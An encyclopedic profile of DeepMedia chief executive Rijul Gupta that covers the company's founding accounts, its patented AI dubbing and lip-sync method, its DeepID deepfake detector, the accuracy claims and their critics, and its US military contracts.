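# Rijul Gupta and DeepMedia: from machine-learning engineer to chief executive of a deepfake company

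## Education, early engineering work and the founding of DeepMedia

Rijul Gupta is an American machine-learning engineer and the chief executive of DeepMedia, a San Francisco Bay Area company that makes artificial speech and video and sells software for detecting them. He founded the company with Emma Brown in 2017. Its translation product, DubSync, re-voices a video so that the speaker appears to speak another language. The US Air Force has become a customer for its detection software. In April 2024, Gupta testified about election deepfakes before a US Senate subcommittee. The latest source that lists him as chief executive is NAB Show's *Rijul Gupta*, a speaker biography for an April 2025 session at the American broadcasters' convention.

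Almost all public information about Gupta's life before DeepMedia comes from Gupta or the company, in biographies, slides and interviews. Outside institutions document only parts of Gupta's later career. For example, the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) describes DeepMedia's detection technology on its website, and the Senate published Gupta's testimony.

### Deepfakes, generators and detectors

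Synthetic media are images, audio or video made or altered with AI, for any purpose. A deepfake is synthetic media that convincingly shows a person saying or doing something they did not. The word joins "deep learning" and "fake". Ryan Ofman, DeepMedia's head of science communication, explained on the podcast Software Engineering Daily that it began as the username of someone who posted some of the first examples on Reddit.

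In this ordinary sense, DeepMedia's business is making deepfakes, since a dubbed speaker appears to pronounce sentences in a language that he or she may not know. Tech Brew's 2022 profile, *Meet the company working with the Air Force to detect deepfakes*, opens with that point. Gupta gave senators a narrower definition. In *Written Testimony of Rijul Gupta*, Gupta (2024) reserved the word for images, audio and video that AI has generated or manipulated "in a manner that may harm or mislead the public", and left out text. The harm clause matters commercially because it means that an authorised dub that misleads nobody is not a deepfake. The company had used the word more loosely a few months earlier. Its November 2023 slides, *Empowering Research with AI-Driven Media Forensics and Detection* (2023), define deepfakes by technique, as the convincing replacement of one person's likeness with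 another's, and elsewhere include text.

A generator is a model that produces synthetic faces, voices or images. Engineers build one by running it over a very large collection of recordings of real people until it can produce new material with the same characteristics. Gupta's testimony names three kinds of technique behind modern generators:

- In a generative adversarial network, two neural networks train against each other. One produces faces, while the other receives a mixture of real and produced faces and guesses which are which. Each correct guess leads to an adjustment in the first network, and each wrong guess to an adjustment in the second, so both improve.
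- A diffusion model learns to remove visual noise from a picture a little at a time. It can then start from pure noise and finish with a picture that never existed.
- A transformer compares each part of its input with the other parts. In a video of someone talking, that helps to keep the eyebrows in step with the mouth.

A detector estimates whether a piece of media is real or synthetic. Ofman said that engineers train it on thousands of samples they already know to be real or fake, and that corrections gradually move it from more or less random guessing towards features that the fakes share and the real recordings lack. A detector therefore depends heavily on which fakes its makers had available. Columbia Journalism Review's *What Journalists Should Know About Deepfake Detection Technology in 2025* cites a 2023 meta-analysis which found that audio detectors performed impressively on material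 like their training data but much worse on anything else. This is one practical reason for a single company to build both generators and detectors. Tech Brew reported that DeepMedia keeps producing new fakes with its own generators and trains its detectors on them.

In 2017, Reddit users were putting celebrities' faces into existing footage with what Ofman called very basic versions of the later models. The usual method needed many pictures of two people. One network learned to compress either person's face into a short code that captured its pose and expression. Two other networks each learned to rebuild one person's face from that code. The forger then ran the code from each frame of the first person through the network that rebuilt the second, which produced a video of the second person's face copying the first person's expressions.

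In the most famous early example, from 2018, Barack Obama seems to speak words that come from the comedian Jordan Peele. AI altered only the face, and Peele impersonated Obama's voice. The video used no synthesised speech or translation, so it demonstrated perhaps half of what a company would need to dub people into foreign languages in their own voices.

### What the biographies say about Gupta's earlier career

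The NAB Show biography is the fullest account of Gupta's career. According to it, Gupta has a degree "in Machine Learning" from Yale University and spent more than seven years as a machine-learning engineer, building and selling software for object recognition, pattern matching and product recommendation to companies such as Nike, Nordstrom, GAP and Bloomingdale's. DeepMedia's slides carry nearly the same text, and the sentence about Yale also appears on Qwoted, a service that connects journalists with experts. Because the wording is so similar, all three probably come from one original and do little to corroborate one another.

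None of the three gives the degree's formal name, level or year. "In Machine Learning" may be the degree's title or Gupta's focus within a broader subject. The slides offer faint support for the second possibility. They credit Ofman with a Yale degree "focused in machine learning", and a company biographer might easily have shortened a similar phrase for Gupta. The slides also describe DeepMedia's founders as Yale graduates, again without dates. So far, the only evidence for the degree is Gupta's and the company's own statements.

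In retail, object-recognition software finds and labels the items in a photograph, such as a shoe or a handbag. Pattern matching can then look for similar items in a catalogue, and a recommendation system ranks what to show the shopper next. Some of this carries over to deepfakes, since a detector usually has to find a face in the frame before it can examine it. The biographies are the only evidence for Gupta's retail work, and they give no employer, product or dates for any of the four retailers. They also do not make clear whether he sold the software as an employee, as a contractor or through an earlier business of his own. According to the NAB Show text, his whole entrepreneurial career has centred on deepfakes and the technology behind them, which makes an earlier retail start-up less likely.

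The lengths of time that Gupta gives are consistent with each other. More than seven years of engineering before 2017 would mean that Gupta started in 2010 or earlier. In April 2024 Gupta told the Senate subcommittee of "over 15 years of experience" in developing AI algorithms, which would mean starting by early 2009.

A further claim is that Gupta was a finalist for the Thiel Fellowship. The investor Peter Thiel started the fellowship in 2011 to give young people $100,000 each to leave college and found a company, according to Inc42's *Thiel 20 Under 20*. A finalist would therefore have been about college age in 2011 or later. If Gupta was one, an engineering career that began by 2010 must have begun before or during college. That is quite possible, as many programmers start young, but the "7+ years" in the slides would then probably include a student's part-time or freelance work, which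 most readers would not assume from the phrase.

Being a finalist also did not guarantee a fellowship. Entrepreneur reported that the programme cut its applicants to 40 finalists, and Inc42 put the number of awards at 20, so about half of the finalists would have received no money. The biographies are again the only source for Gupta having been a finalist, and they do not give the year.

The biographies also place Gupta on the Forbes Next 1000, the business magazine's list of entrepreneurs. They print this honour next to his earlier career, but it belongs to the DeepMedia years. Georgetown McDonough's *MBA Student Named to Forbes Next 1000 List* describes the list as new in the year it included Tara Gupta, a member of the business school's class of 2022, and DeepMedia was several years old by then. Tara Gupta is a different person, the founder of two sustainability companies. The only source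 for Rijul Gupta's own place on the list, and for the statement that Forbes named him a deepfake "thought leader", is the biographical text, which cites neither an edition nor an article.

The biographies also call Gupta a patented inventor. The slides credit DeepMedia with two granted US patents but give no patent numbers. The whole account is plausible for a programmer who went on to found an AI company, but it comes from Gupta and DeepMedia themselves, and no independent record yet confirms the Yale degree, the retail clients or the two honours.

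### Emma Brown, and who counts as a founder

DeepMedia's slides list Brown as chief operating officer, with Yale degrees in Russian and Eastern European studies and in political science. The company says she speaks English, Russian, Ukrainian, Croatian, Spanish and Mandarin, and calls her a linguistics expert. Neither degree is in linguistics, so the term seems to refer to her command of languages rather than academic training in how language works. As with Gupta's degree, the source for these credentials is the company itself.

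Brown's languages suited both DeepMedia's dubbing and its detection work. The company needed people who could judge whether a translated voice sounded right, and the slides connect her with its dubbing for film and television. For detection, it collected real and AI-written text in English, Mandarin, Russian and Ukrainian, all of which Brown speaks. Military interest in Russia and China would be enough to explain the choice of languages, but having a senior officer who could read the material must have helped.

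Sources differ on whether Gupta founded or co-founded DeepMedia. Tech Brew wrote in 2022 that he co-founded it with Brown, and called him "co-founder and CEO" in *How this deepfake detection startup is working with the Pentagon* (2023). The Qwoted biography uses "CEO and Co-founder". The Senate testimony lists him as "Founder and CEO" on the title page and in the opening paragraph, and does not mention Brown. A news article from the same month also used "Founder and CEO", in an extract that DeepMedia included among the press clippings in its *Synthetic media expert finds no voice match between Scarlett Johansson’s real voice* (2024).

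"Co-founder" is a more accurate title for Gupta than "founder", though "founder" is not strictly false for one of two founders. Tech Brew's account supports "co-founder", as do DeepMedia's own slides, which credit the company's founding to "Yale Graduates", in the plural. The official witness list for the hearing, in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of AI* (2024), lists Gupta only as "CEO", while it lists Ben Colman of the rival detection company Reality Defender as "CEO and Co-Founder". There is no sign that Gupta and Brown have quarreled over the title.

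### Two accounts of how DeepMedia began

DeepMedia has two origin stories. In the one Tech Brew published in 2022, Gupta and Brown started the company in 2017 so that Gupta could communicate in Hindi with his extended family, and they built a tool called DubSync. Gupta gave the magazine an interview, but the article tells this story in the reporter's own words.

Ofman told the other story on Software Engineering Daily. He said that Gupta saw his first deepfake, the video of Obama and Peele, and realised that people would no longer be able to trust what they saw. "From that moment," Ofman said, Gupta founded DeepMedia. This conflicts with the dates, since the video appeared in 2018 and Ofman had just said that the company had been around since 2017. He later placed the first Reddit deepfakes in "about 2017" and "way before" Peele's video, which again puts the video after the founding. Ofman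 was probably also repeating what others had told him. According to the November 2023 slides, he had three years' experience of building machine-learning software, all gained while studying at Yale, so he is unlikely to have been at DeepMedia in 2017.

Both stories can be largely true if one explains the company's translation work and the other its detection work. Gupta and Brown would have begun with translation in 2017, and the Obama video would have pushed them towards detection a year or more later. This order matches Tech Brew's article, in which the team took up detection in the years after the company's debut. Ofman's later remark in the same interview, that "universal translation" was part of the reason for founding the company, also supports it. If so, his only mistake was to link the Obama video to the founding of the company rather than to the start of its detection work.

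The simplest explanation for the dates is that DeepMedia began as a translation project and later added detection, but there are other possibilities. Gupta may have seen an earlier, obscure deepfake in 2017, which the famous one replaced as people retold the story, though there is no evidence for this. Or Gupta and Brown may have first experimented with the idea in 2017 and started a proper company later. That would fit the Obama story but contradict the founding year on DeepMedia's own slides. Neither account cites an incorporation record that would settle the matter.

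The founding story also changed with what the company was selling. When Tech Brew covered DeepMedia in 2022, the company had a dubbing product on the market and was still developing a detector. By April 2024 Gupta was introducing it to senators as a "Deepfake Detection and AI Security company" and did not mention dubbing. The NAB Show biography likewise says that he created DeepMedia to protect deepfake technology from destructive uses, and leaves out the story about his relatives and Hindi. Early alarm about fakes is a better pitch for a security firm than a wish to talk to one's family, which is a reason to give the older, family story more weight. But that story does not explain everything, since Hindi is not among the six languages that the company credits to Brown, and neither story says how she came to join Gupta in the project.

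## Translating and dubbing video with synthetic voices and faces

Conventional dubbing replaces a film's soundtrack but not the picture, so viewers hear a different person's voice and see lips that don't match the words. DubSync, DeepMedia's first product, is designed to fix both problems by producing the translation in a voice like the speaker's and redrawing the mouth to match.

Gupta and Brown's patent application, *Audio and Video Translator* (Canadian Intellectual Property Office, 2022), describes the method in the most technical detail. Like most patent applications, it lists several alternatives for almost every component, so it explains how such a system can work but not exactly which software DubSync's customers were using.

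### From an English sentence to a Hindi one

Suppose a woman records a video for her cousin and says in English, "I'll call you tomorrow." A natural Hindi version would be "Main tumhe kal phone karungi."

The software first cleans up the sound and works out who is speaking when, which engineers call diarization. This is trivial with one speaker, but a film scene may have several people talking over each other. Gupta and Brown's system can then also track each face and check whose lips are moving. Lip movements also help distinguish similar sounds. "B" and "V" can sound alike in a poor recording, but the lips close only for "B".

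Speech recognition then turns the sound into text. Dubbing also requires the start and end times of each word or sound, which Gupta and Brown record to the nearest 0.05 seconds, along with pauses, coughs and laughs. Another model labels each stretch of speech with an emotion, such as anger or sarcasm, and can estimate the speaker's age and gender.

Those labels matter in the next step, machine translation. "Karungi" marks the speaker as a woman, whereas a man would say "karunga". The English text doesn't show the speaker's gender, so a translator working from text alone would have to guess. "Tumhe" is a familiar form of "you" that suits a cousin but would be rude to a grandparent, and no label in the application covers that distinction. A person might have to correct it, and the application lets users edit the translation before the software turns it into speech.

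A translation can also take longer to say than the original. The English sentence has six syllables and the Hindi one has eight, so the Hindi voice must speak faster, run over or use other words. Gupta and Brown's translation model can search for alternative wordings that fit the original pace. It compares the two languages by converting both to the International Phonetic Alphabet, which represents sounds rather than spellings.

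For some versions of the system, Gupta and Brown set a target of at most a 20% difference in "hamming distance" between the English and Hindi phonetic characters. Hamming distance is the number of positions at which two strings of equal length have different symbols. Taken literally, the target would require at least four out of five Hindi sounds to match the English sound in the same position, and hardly any translation would pass. They probably meant something looser, such as a similar length and rhythm.

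A text-to-speech model then produces the Hindi audio. The simplest version of the system can use an off-the-shelf service from a company such as Google or Amazon, which provides a stock voice. A more advanced version applies the characteristics of the woman's voice in her English recording to the Hindi speech. Gupta and Brown put the "vocal match" at roughly 99% if the model has trained on recordings of the same speaker, and at about 80% or better if it has not. They do not explain how they measured the match, so it is hard to know whether the cousin would recognise the woman's voice at 80%. The software then mixes the new speech with the original background sound.

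### Redrawing the mouth

A phoneme is the smallest unit of sound that can distinguish one word from another, like the "p" and "b" in "pat" and "bat". Ofman told Software Engineering Daily that DeepMedia breaks the translated audio into phonemes and maps each to a mouth movement. Its models learn these movements from hundreds or thousands of hours of people speaking the relevant languages.

This is necessary because, with the original picture, the Hindi sentence would look wrong from the first syllable. It begins with "m", for which the lips must close, while the woman's lips are open for the English "I". The lips must close again in the middle of "tumhe", but in the English sentence they close only for the "m" of "tomorrow".

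Some phonemes, such as "p", "b" and "m", look almost identical on the lips. One phoneme can also look different depending on its neighbours. The lips round during the "t" in "too", for example, but not during the "t" in "tea". In *A Mouth Full of Words*, Taylor, Theobald and Matthews used this loose match between sounds and mouth shapes to dub video without changing the picture. Their software searched for other words that would fit the speaker's existing lip movements, and found a vast number of possible sequences. But very few of those sequences would be an accurate Hindi version of the original line, so a translator, who has to keep the meaning, has far more freedom if the picture can be changed.

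For this step, Gupta and Brown suggest retraining an existing lip-sync model called Wav2Lip on their own data. The software follows each face through the video and cuts it out of the frame. The model takes the cropped face and the Hindi audio and produces the same face with a new mouth. During training, engineers black out part of the face so that the model learns to fill it in. The result may be only 96 pixels across, which would look blurred in a 4K picture 3,840 pixels wide. A second network can enlarge and sharpen the face before the software puts it back into the frame.

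A full-face deepfake regenerates the whole face, which is necessary when one person impersonates another, but a translated video already shows the right person. Ofman said that developers were trying both methods and that he expected mouth-only replacement to prevail for translation. It leaves the actor's eyes and eyebrows unchanged and gives the model fewer chances to make mistakes.

The drawback is that the rest of the body still moves to the English speech. The hands may stress a word that comes later in the Hindi sentence, and the throat moves to the wrong rhythm. Ofman said, without citing a test, that he could probably spot an AI dub from the teeth and body movements if someone had warned him, but a person scrolling on a phone would never know.

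Such claims were difficult to check at the time. Honey Gupta, who works at Amazon Prime Video and is not DeepMedia's founder, wrote in *Perceptual Synchronization Scoring of Dubbed Content using Phoneme-Viseme Agreement* (2024) that evidence of how well lip-sync methods worked was still weak because the field had no general way to measure it. The paper proposes a score based on the mouth shapes viewers would expect from the dubbed sound.

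### What the patents cover

The US patent office granted patent 11,551,664 to DeepMedia on 10 January 2023, with Gupta and Brown (2023), in *Audio and video translator*, as the inventors. They had filed the full application in May 2022, a year after a provisional one. The summary in the Canadian version sets out this sequence:

1. Take a recording and choose a different language for the output.
2. Divide the speech into segments, identify the speaker of each and record the timing of the words or sounds.
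3. Transcribe the speech.
4. Identify its emotion and tone.
5. Translate the text and the labels together, so that the result has a similar pace and emotion.
6. Generate speech from both.

Redrawing the lips is optional, so the invention is mainly a way of translating speech. Its legal protection depends on the patent's granted claims, which can be narrower than a summary.

DeepMedia's best claim to originality is probably the way it combines timing, emotion and translation, since the individual parts already existed. Gupta and Brown write that "any" known system could do many of the jobs, including diarization. *Translating between spoken languages with emotion in audio and video media streams* (Kumar, Pichaimurthy and Seetharam, 2021), a Rovi Guides patent on speech translation that takes account of emotion, was granted five months before DeepMedia filed its full application.

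Other people could also build a basic dubbing system. In June 2023, a student project called Dubble, described in a University of Pennsylvania design document (2023), combined existing tools into a similar system. It used Whisper to transcribe speech, Google Translate to translate it, Coqui to generate the voice and Wav2Lip to sync the lips. By then, a company in this business needed better output than the free tools could produce, or better access to customers.

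DeepMedia counted two patents in its November 2023 slides. The second is most likely number 11,908,449, which has the same title and inventors as the first. But the inventor-ranking site Patent Leaderboard dates the grant of that patent to 20 February 2024, three months after the slides. The company may have counted the patent before it was granted, or meant a different one.

The same site lists a diabetes-screening patent under Rijul Gupta's name, also from February 2024. It has no obvious connection with DeepMedia and may belong to a namesake. Patent Leaderboard lists two patents from 2025 that fit the company's work better. One, with Brown as co-inventor, covers generative adversarial networks. The other covers tracking an object across video frames, as a dubbing system must do with a face.

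### DubSync, PolyTalk and their customers

In August 2022, DubSync could make a person appear to speak any of ten languages. DeepMedia had about 20 people, and Gupta told Tech Brew that it was on track for revenue of $300,000 to $500,000 that year. That is $15,000 to $25,000 per person, too little to pay a full-time engineering team in the Bay Area, so the company must have had other money, or many of the 20 must have worked part-time or for little pay. The revenue figure does not separate dubbing from detection, so dubbing may have brought in less.

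The company said at the time that it was working with some of the biggest names in streaming, but would not name them. The following year, DeepMedia's slides listed "current dubbing / facial reanimation efforts" with the film studio Lionsgate, the post-production company Deluxe, the Colombian broadcaster Caracol and Netflix. It gave no film titles, dates or languages. DeepMedia is the only source for the four names, and "efforts" could mean anything from a paid contract to an unpaid trial, so the list is best read as DeepMedia's claim to have had some dealings with these companies, not as proof that they were customers.

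The same slide mentions a second product, PolyTalk, as an example of the company's "high-end, cross-language Deepfake voice and face products", but does not explain how it differed from DubSync. The slide uses "Deepfake" more broadly than Gupta did when he defined the term for senators five months later.

### Jobs and consent

The case for AI dubbing is strongest for videos that nobody would have paid to dub conventionally. Local news reports and school lessons, for example, rarely have a budget for translators, actors and a studio. Dubbing also helps people who can't use subtitles, and Google's *Improving Video Voice Dubbing Through Deep Learning* recommends it for viewers who have trouble reading or seeing. Ofman hoped dubbing would help foreign films reach new audiences, as the Korean film *Parasite* already had.

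Films are a harder case because people already dub them for a living. In conventional dubbing, translators fit the lines to the actors' lip movements and voice actors perform them. DeepMedia's method automates both tasks. Its patent application allows people to check the transcript, the translation, the voice and the finished video, but correcting a machine's lines is a different job from performing them, and a production would probably need fewer reviewers than actors.

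Ofman called the industry's fear "very reasonable and understandable". He replied that people who use AI tools would always be needed, and that AI could translate a film without taking anything away from the acting. The first point may be true, but it is little help to a Hindi voice actor whose part now goes to a synthetic copy of the American star. The second is overstated, because an actor's mouth is part of the performance and the software replaces it.

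*Artificial intelligence* (2022), an article in the magazine of WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency, advises that using a celebrity's likeness in a deepfake probably requires consent in the United States, with exceptions such as parody. An actor who agreed to appear in an English film may not have agreed to be dubbed into Hindi with a synthetic voice, depending on the contract. The steps in DeepMedia's patent summary do not include a check for permission.

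Consent also matters for the recordings used to train the models. Ofman said that DeepMedia had paid some people for their time and likeness, but that much of its material came from open datasets of publicly accessible films and audiobooks. He said the company tried to be "very mindful" of the people in them. But narrators who made their audiobooks free to the public may never have agreed to let their recordings be used to build synthetic voices.

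### DubSync's later history and AI dubbing in 2025 and 2026

It is unclear whether DeepMedia still sells DubSync. When it announced an Air Force contract in May 2023, the company still described itself as a synthetic media business (AIwire, 2023). That October it called itself a pioneer in models for "content authenticity and accessibility", where "accessibility" may refer to translation. By June 2024, its website's press page was almost entirely about detection and did not mention DubSync.

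The name was still in use that spring, when an entry in an online directory of AI tools, *dubsync.ai* (2024), described a service called DubSync AI that translated video into more than 20 languages, with voice cloning and lip-syncing. This may well be DeepMedia's product with support for twice as many languages, but the entry does not name the company behind it. The most likely explanation is that dubbing became a side business as DeepMedia turned to detection.

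Meanwhile, larger companies began to offer similar services. Adobe's *Break language barriers with easy AI dubbing* advertises dubbing into more than 15 languages, including Hindi, in the speaker's own voice. *End-to-End Indian Language Dubbing with Zero-Shot Speaker Preservation* (Raju and Konam, 2025) presented a system, already used by teachers and video creators, that copies a voice without first training on that speaker. Deepdub's *Live Dubbing* now offers broadcasters live translation in cloned voices, with a delay the company puts at about an eighth of a second.

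The Indian company NeuralGarage used AI to alter the actors' lip movements in the Hindi film *War 2* for its Telugu release in August 2025. The company called *War 2* the first film visually converted from one language to another. exchange4media's *NeuralGarage’s VisualDub enables lip-sync for multi-language theatrical films* reports that films using the technology have since appeared on Netflix and Prime Video. According to *Indian startup claims to solve Bollywood’s dubbing dilemma with AI lip-syncing*, *War 2* received a certificate as an original Telugu film rather than a dubbed one.

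## Deepfake detection, military contracts and disputed accuracy

DeepMedia released its deepfake detection platform, DeepID, in August 2023. Like the company's dubbing software, DeepID finds the faces in a video, isolates the voices and works out who is speaking. It then looks for signs that a machine produced the faces or voices.

### How DeepID checks a video

DeepMedia's November 2023 slides use the example of a fake video in which Hillary Clinton appears to speak warmly of Ron DeSantis, then a Republican presidential candidate. DeepID stores the video, splits it into still frames and separates the soundtrack. It then finds each face, follows it from frame to frame and extracts the voice, so the detectors receive only a cropped face and clean speech. The company told Software Engineering Daily (2024) that a video with one or two people and a static background is much easier to judge than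 one with 20 or 30 people.

As in dubbing, the software also transcribes the speech, matches each line to a face, and can translate the transcript into English. These features let an analyst quickly see who appears to be saying what, but they don't detect fakes.

Face detectors then check the material for visual flaws, unnatural movements and features that change from one frame to the next. Voice detectors examine pitch and spectrograms, which show the sound energy at each frequency over time. Engineers trained one voice detector to predict hidden parts of recordings, a common way to teach a model the patterns of speech. One of DeepMedia's text detectors measures perplexity, or how badly a language model predicts each next word, and how much perplexity varies through the text. AI-written text tends to be more predictable and more even than human writing.

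DeepMedia told Software Engineering Daily that it uses several detectors because no single one works well on every kind of fake. One may be good at faces and another at the boundary between a person and the background. Another algorithm combines their scores, taking each one's confidence into account. The report gives an overall confidence level, the times of possible manipulation, the transcript and the names of any people the system recognises. By May 2024 the company was sorting results into four grades, from no signs of manipulation to significant signs. It also used heatmaps to show which parts of a picture had affected the result, so a person could check them.

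### What the accuracy figures leave out

The slides give these totals for DeepMedia's datasets and these accuracies for its detectors:

| Material | Fake samples | Real samples | Overall accuracy | Range of the three detectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voice | over 1 million | over 2 million | 98% | 97–99% |
| Faces | over 100,000 | over 50,000 | 98% | 94–99% |
| Text | over 500,000 | over 200,000 | 85% | 82–88% |

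DeepMedia gives its accuracy figures without stating how many items were tested, who ran the tests or what share of the items were real. That share can change the score a lot. If two-thirds of the test faces were fake, as in the company's collection, a program that called every face fake would be 67% accurate. A single accuracy figure also doesn't separate missed fakes from false positives, which are real items wrongly labeled as fake.

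The slides' appendix breaks down the face results by four research datasets: Celeb-DF, DeeperForensics, DFDC and FFIW. All except FFIW also appear in the list of DeepMedia's training data. The company probably set aside separate videos for testing, as developers normally do, but those videos would come from the same generators as the training videos, so a high score on them is weak evidence that the detector works on generators absent from its training data.

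The overall figure of 98% for faces is also a little odd. The three detectors scored 94%, 96% and 99%, which average about 96%. If 98% is their combined score, the combination did slightly worse than the best detector alone. It might still be more reliable on unfamiliar fakes, but that would need a separate test.

DeepMedia did test harder conditions, using altered audio and images and faces from 128 to 1,024 pixels across. It concluded that the voice detectors performed well, but that detection at very low resolutions and of AI-written text needed more work. Low resolution is a practical problem because suspicious videos have often been copied and compressed several times before people see them.

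### Whether making deepfakes helps to catch them

Gupta argues that DeepMedia detects deepfakes better because it also makes them. He told Tech Brew in 2023 that competitors were "very reactionary", whereas his company followed research on generators and could see where the technology was going.

There is a good case for this, since a company that runs a generator itself can produce thousands of videos it knows are fake. DeepMedia said it generated and tested such data within a week or two after a new generator appeared, so it was still reacting to new generators, though quickly.

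Making its own data also lets the company fill gaps in public datasets. Gupta told Tech Brew in 2022 that those datasets contained too few Black and Latino people and too many men, so a detector trained only on them might classify fakes of minorities as authentic. To illustrate the balance in DeepMedia's own data, he gave the figures of 50,000 videos of white people and 55,000 of people of colour.

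Outside researchers share the complaint about old data. Barrington, Bohacek and Farid (2026) write in *The DeepSpeak Dataset* that common training datasets rely on low-quality, outdated generators. New data also becomes outdated quickly. GAO, the US Congress's audit office, warns that detection methods tend to lead developers to build more sophisticated fakes.

But homemade fakes help only if they resemble other people's fakes. One DeepMedia slide lists about 593,000 fake voice samples by source, with 500,000 labeled "DM Custom", presumably the company's own generator. A detector could learn that generator's quirks very well and still miss a voice made with other software.

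Training a detector on a new generator can also make it worse at recognizing real voices. In a 2024 test by the US broadcaster NPR, which Michigan Public (2024) published, reporters told the detection company AI or Not which service had produced their fake audio clips. The company then released an updated detector that caught most of the fakes but also mistook more real voices for AI. DeepMedia's method may not have this problem, but its overall accuracy figures are not enough to tell whether it does.

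Gupta's most striking evidence is a demonstration for the Air Force. According to Tech Brew, DeepMedia beat competitors for an Air Force award by showing that only its own detectors could catch the deepfakes it had generated. This exposed a gap in the other tools that an enemy with a new generator might also exploit. But DeepMedia had almost certainly trained its detectors on similar fakes, which its competitors had no chance to do, so a competitor might have won the same contest with its own fakes.

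To show that its detectors generalise, DeepMedia would need outsiders to make fakes with generators that none of the competing tools had been trained on. They would also have to include real videos, because a detector that labels every video fake would get a perfect score on a test containing only fakes.

### From 95% to 99% and back

In August 2022, Gupta told Tech Brew that DeepMedia's detectors were about 95% accurate on "most" kinds of synthetic faces, voices and aerial imagery, and that the company would not release them until they reached 99%. When it released DeepID a year later, it claimed 99% accuracy for faces and voices but 95% for image manipulation, below the 99% target. The November slides listed 98% for faces and voices, and 85% for text, which DeepID also covered.

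The 99% figure appeared again in May 2024, in Best of AI's *Fooled by AI* (2024), a summary of a Washington Post article. That October, Gupta wrote that DeepMedia "regularly" achieved more than 95% accuracy on images, audio and video, as Edwards (2024) reported for the contracting news site GovConWire. Gupta added that such technology would never be 100% accurate, as he had also said in 2022.

These figures suggest that 99% was never the accuracy of the whole product. They don't show that DeepID got worse, because they cover different media and may come from different tests.

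Even a true 99% can produce a lot of false alarms when fakes are rare. Suppose that a detector is right 99% of the time on both real and fake videos, and that a customer submits 10,000 videos, of which 10 are fake:

- It catches 99% of the 10 fakes, or about 10.
- It wrongly flags 1% of the 9,990 real videos, or about 100.

Only about one alarm in 11 is correct. At 95% accuracy, the detector would still catch nine or ten of the fakes, but it would flag about 500 real videos, so only about 2% of its alarms would be correct.

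Such a detector can still be useful, because a person can check 110 videos far more easily than 10,000. Gupta calls the technology a "force multiplier", which fits that use well. But it is dangerous to treat an alarm as proof. The slides advertise a system that can process millions of videos a day at half a cent per minute. With the same share of fakes, one million videos would produce about 10,000 false alarms. The customer could require a higher score for an alarm, but the system would then miss more fakes.

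### The military contracts and the "$25 million"

Most of DeepMedia's known military funding came through Small Business Innovation Research (SBIR), a US programme that gives small companies a modest first-phase award and a larger second one if the idea looks promising. Defense Daily's *San Francisco-Based Firm Announces DoD SBIR Contracts for Deep Fake Detection* reports two first-phase Air Force awards worth $150,000, which the company announced on 28 November, almost certainly in 2022.

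In May 2023, DeepMedia (2023) announced a $1.25 million second-phase contract from AFWERX, the innovation arm of the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL). The contract was worth at least two and a half times the revenue Gupta had expected for all of 2022. Its purpose was to investigate whether the technology could fill gaps in the Air Force's capabilities, so it does not show that the Air Force had adopted DeepID for everyday use.

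Those three awards total $1.4 million. Best of AI reports at least five military contracts since late 2022, worth nearly $2 million in total, which leaves less than $600,000 for the others.

DeepMedia's slides list a much larger figure, a "$25M CRADA" with AFRL, which the news site Decrypt called a contract. A CRADA is a cooperative research and development agreement between a federal laboratory and an outside partner. Under US law, the laboratory can contribute staff, equipment, facilities and intellectual property, but it cannot give the partner money, though the partner may pay the laboratory.

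The $25 million therefore cannot be a payment to DeepMedia under the CRADA. It may be an estimate of what both sides' contributions were worth, perhaps including DeepMedia's datasets. AFRL's article confirms the collaboration but mentions no sum. Tech Brew's 2022 profile also refers to an AFRL "grant", announced that April, some months before the known SBIR awards. This may have been the CRADA.

The largest single award on record came in January 2025. The US Army gave Deep Media of Oakland a second-phase SBIR contract worth up to $1,499,979 over 18 months, according to HigherGov's *W5170125C0059*, an entry in a database of federal contracts. The entry does not describe the work, so the contract may not involve deepfake detection. A month earlier, the Defense Department had awarded DeepMedia's competitor Hive a $2.4 million detection contract, choosing it from 36 firms, according to Biometric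 Update.

### The Washington Post's criticism

The Washington Post examined DeepMedia and other detection companies in May 2024, a month after Gupta's Senate testimony. The newspaper found, based on LinkedIn profiles, that DeepMedia had only one machine-learning engineer, who had completed an undergraduate degree in astrophysics two years earlier. It found no sign of any PhDs, AI specialists or forensic scientists on the staff.

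LinkedIn can miss contractors, Gupta describes himself as a machine-learning engineer, and someone with a degree in astrophysics can still build a good detector. The size of the team is a more serious concern, because DeepMedia was promising to keep up with every important new generator of voices, faces and images.

Wael Abd-Almageed, a deepfake researcher at Clemson University, objected that "trust me" is not an acceptable argument in science. Hany Farid, a digital forensics expert at the University of California, Berkeley, and a co-author of the DeepSpeak paper, said that four developers had told him that month alone that their detection was nearly perfect. He explained that a start-up can inflate its results by training a detector on one collection of deepfakes and then testing it on more of the same kind.

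Farid has a commercial interest, since his company, GetReal, sells deepfake detection. GetReal also makes strong claims. Columbia Journalism Review quotes its promise to "prevent" deepfakes from compromising its customers' work. Regardless of his motives, Farid's criticism fits DeepMedia's face tests, in which three of the four datasets also supplied training videos.

### DeepMedia's benchmarks and outside tests

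That summer, DeepMedia began offering other researchers material for testing detectors. In *A New Era in Evaluating Deepfake Detection* (2024), the company complained that the fakes used in tests were often a year or two out of date, and offered more than 100,000 fake audio samples. In August, Deep Media (2024) announced a set of 3,000 images, half of them real. The images came from social media and other websites rather than the company's own generators, which makes them a better test than the Air Force demonstration. Researchers could apply for access and check a detector themselves.

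DeepID achieved a ROC AUC of 0.96 on the images, which means it has a 96% chance of scoring a randomly chosen fake image higher than a randomly chosen real one. Accuracy is a different measure that also depends on the cutoff the company sets between real and fake. If the scores for real and fake images followed bell curves of equal width, a ROC AUC of 0.96 would mean at most about 89% accuracy on this even mix, and 95% accuracy would need a ROC AUC of about 0.99. Actual scores rarely follow such curves, so this is a rough estimate, but it suggests that "more than 95%" is optimistic for images like these.

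The company named Purdue University, the University at Buffalo and the research institute SRI International as collaborators on the dataset. That lends the dataset some credibility, but DeepMedia itself reported its product's score. DeepMedia (2024) followed in September with a dataset of more than 200,000 voice samples from 16 generators. Deep Media's *Our Mission*, an undated list of its benchmarks, still marks the accuracy report for a voice dataset of that size as "coming soon".

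There is no known independent score for DeepID. Independent tests of other detectors suggest that it could do much worse on unfamiliar material than on DeepMedia's own. Chandra and colleagues (2025) built Deepfake-Eval-2024 from material that circulated online in 2024, and found that the AUC scores of leading open-source detectors were 45% to 50% lower on it than on older benchmarks. Commercial detectors did better, but not as well as human forensic analysts.

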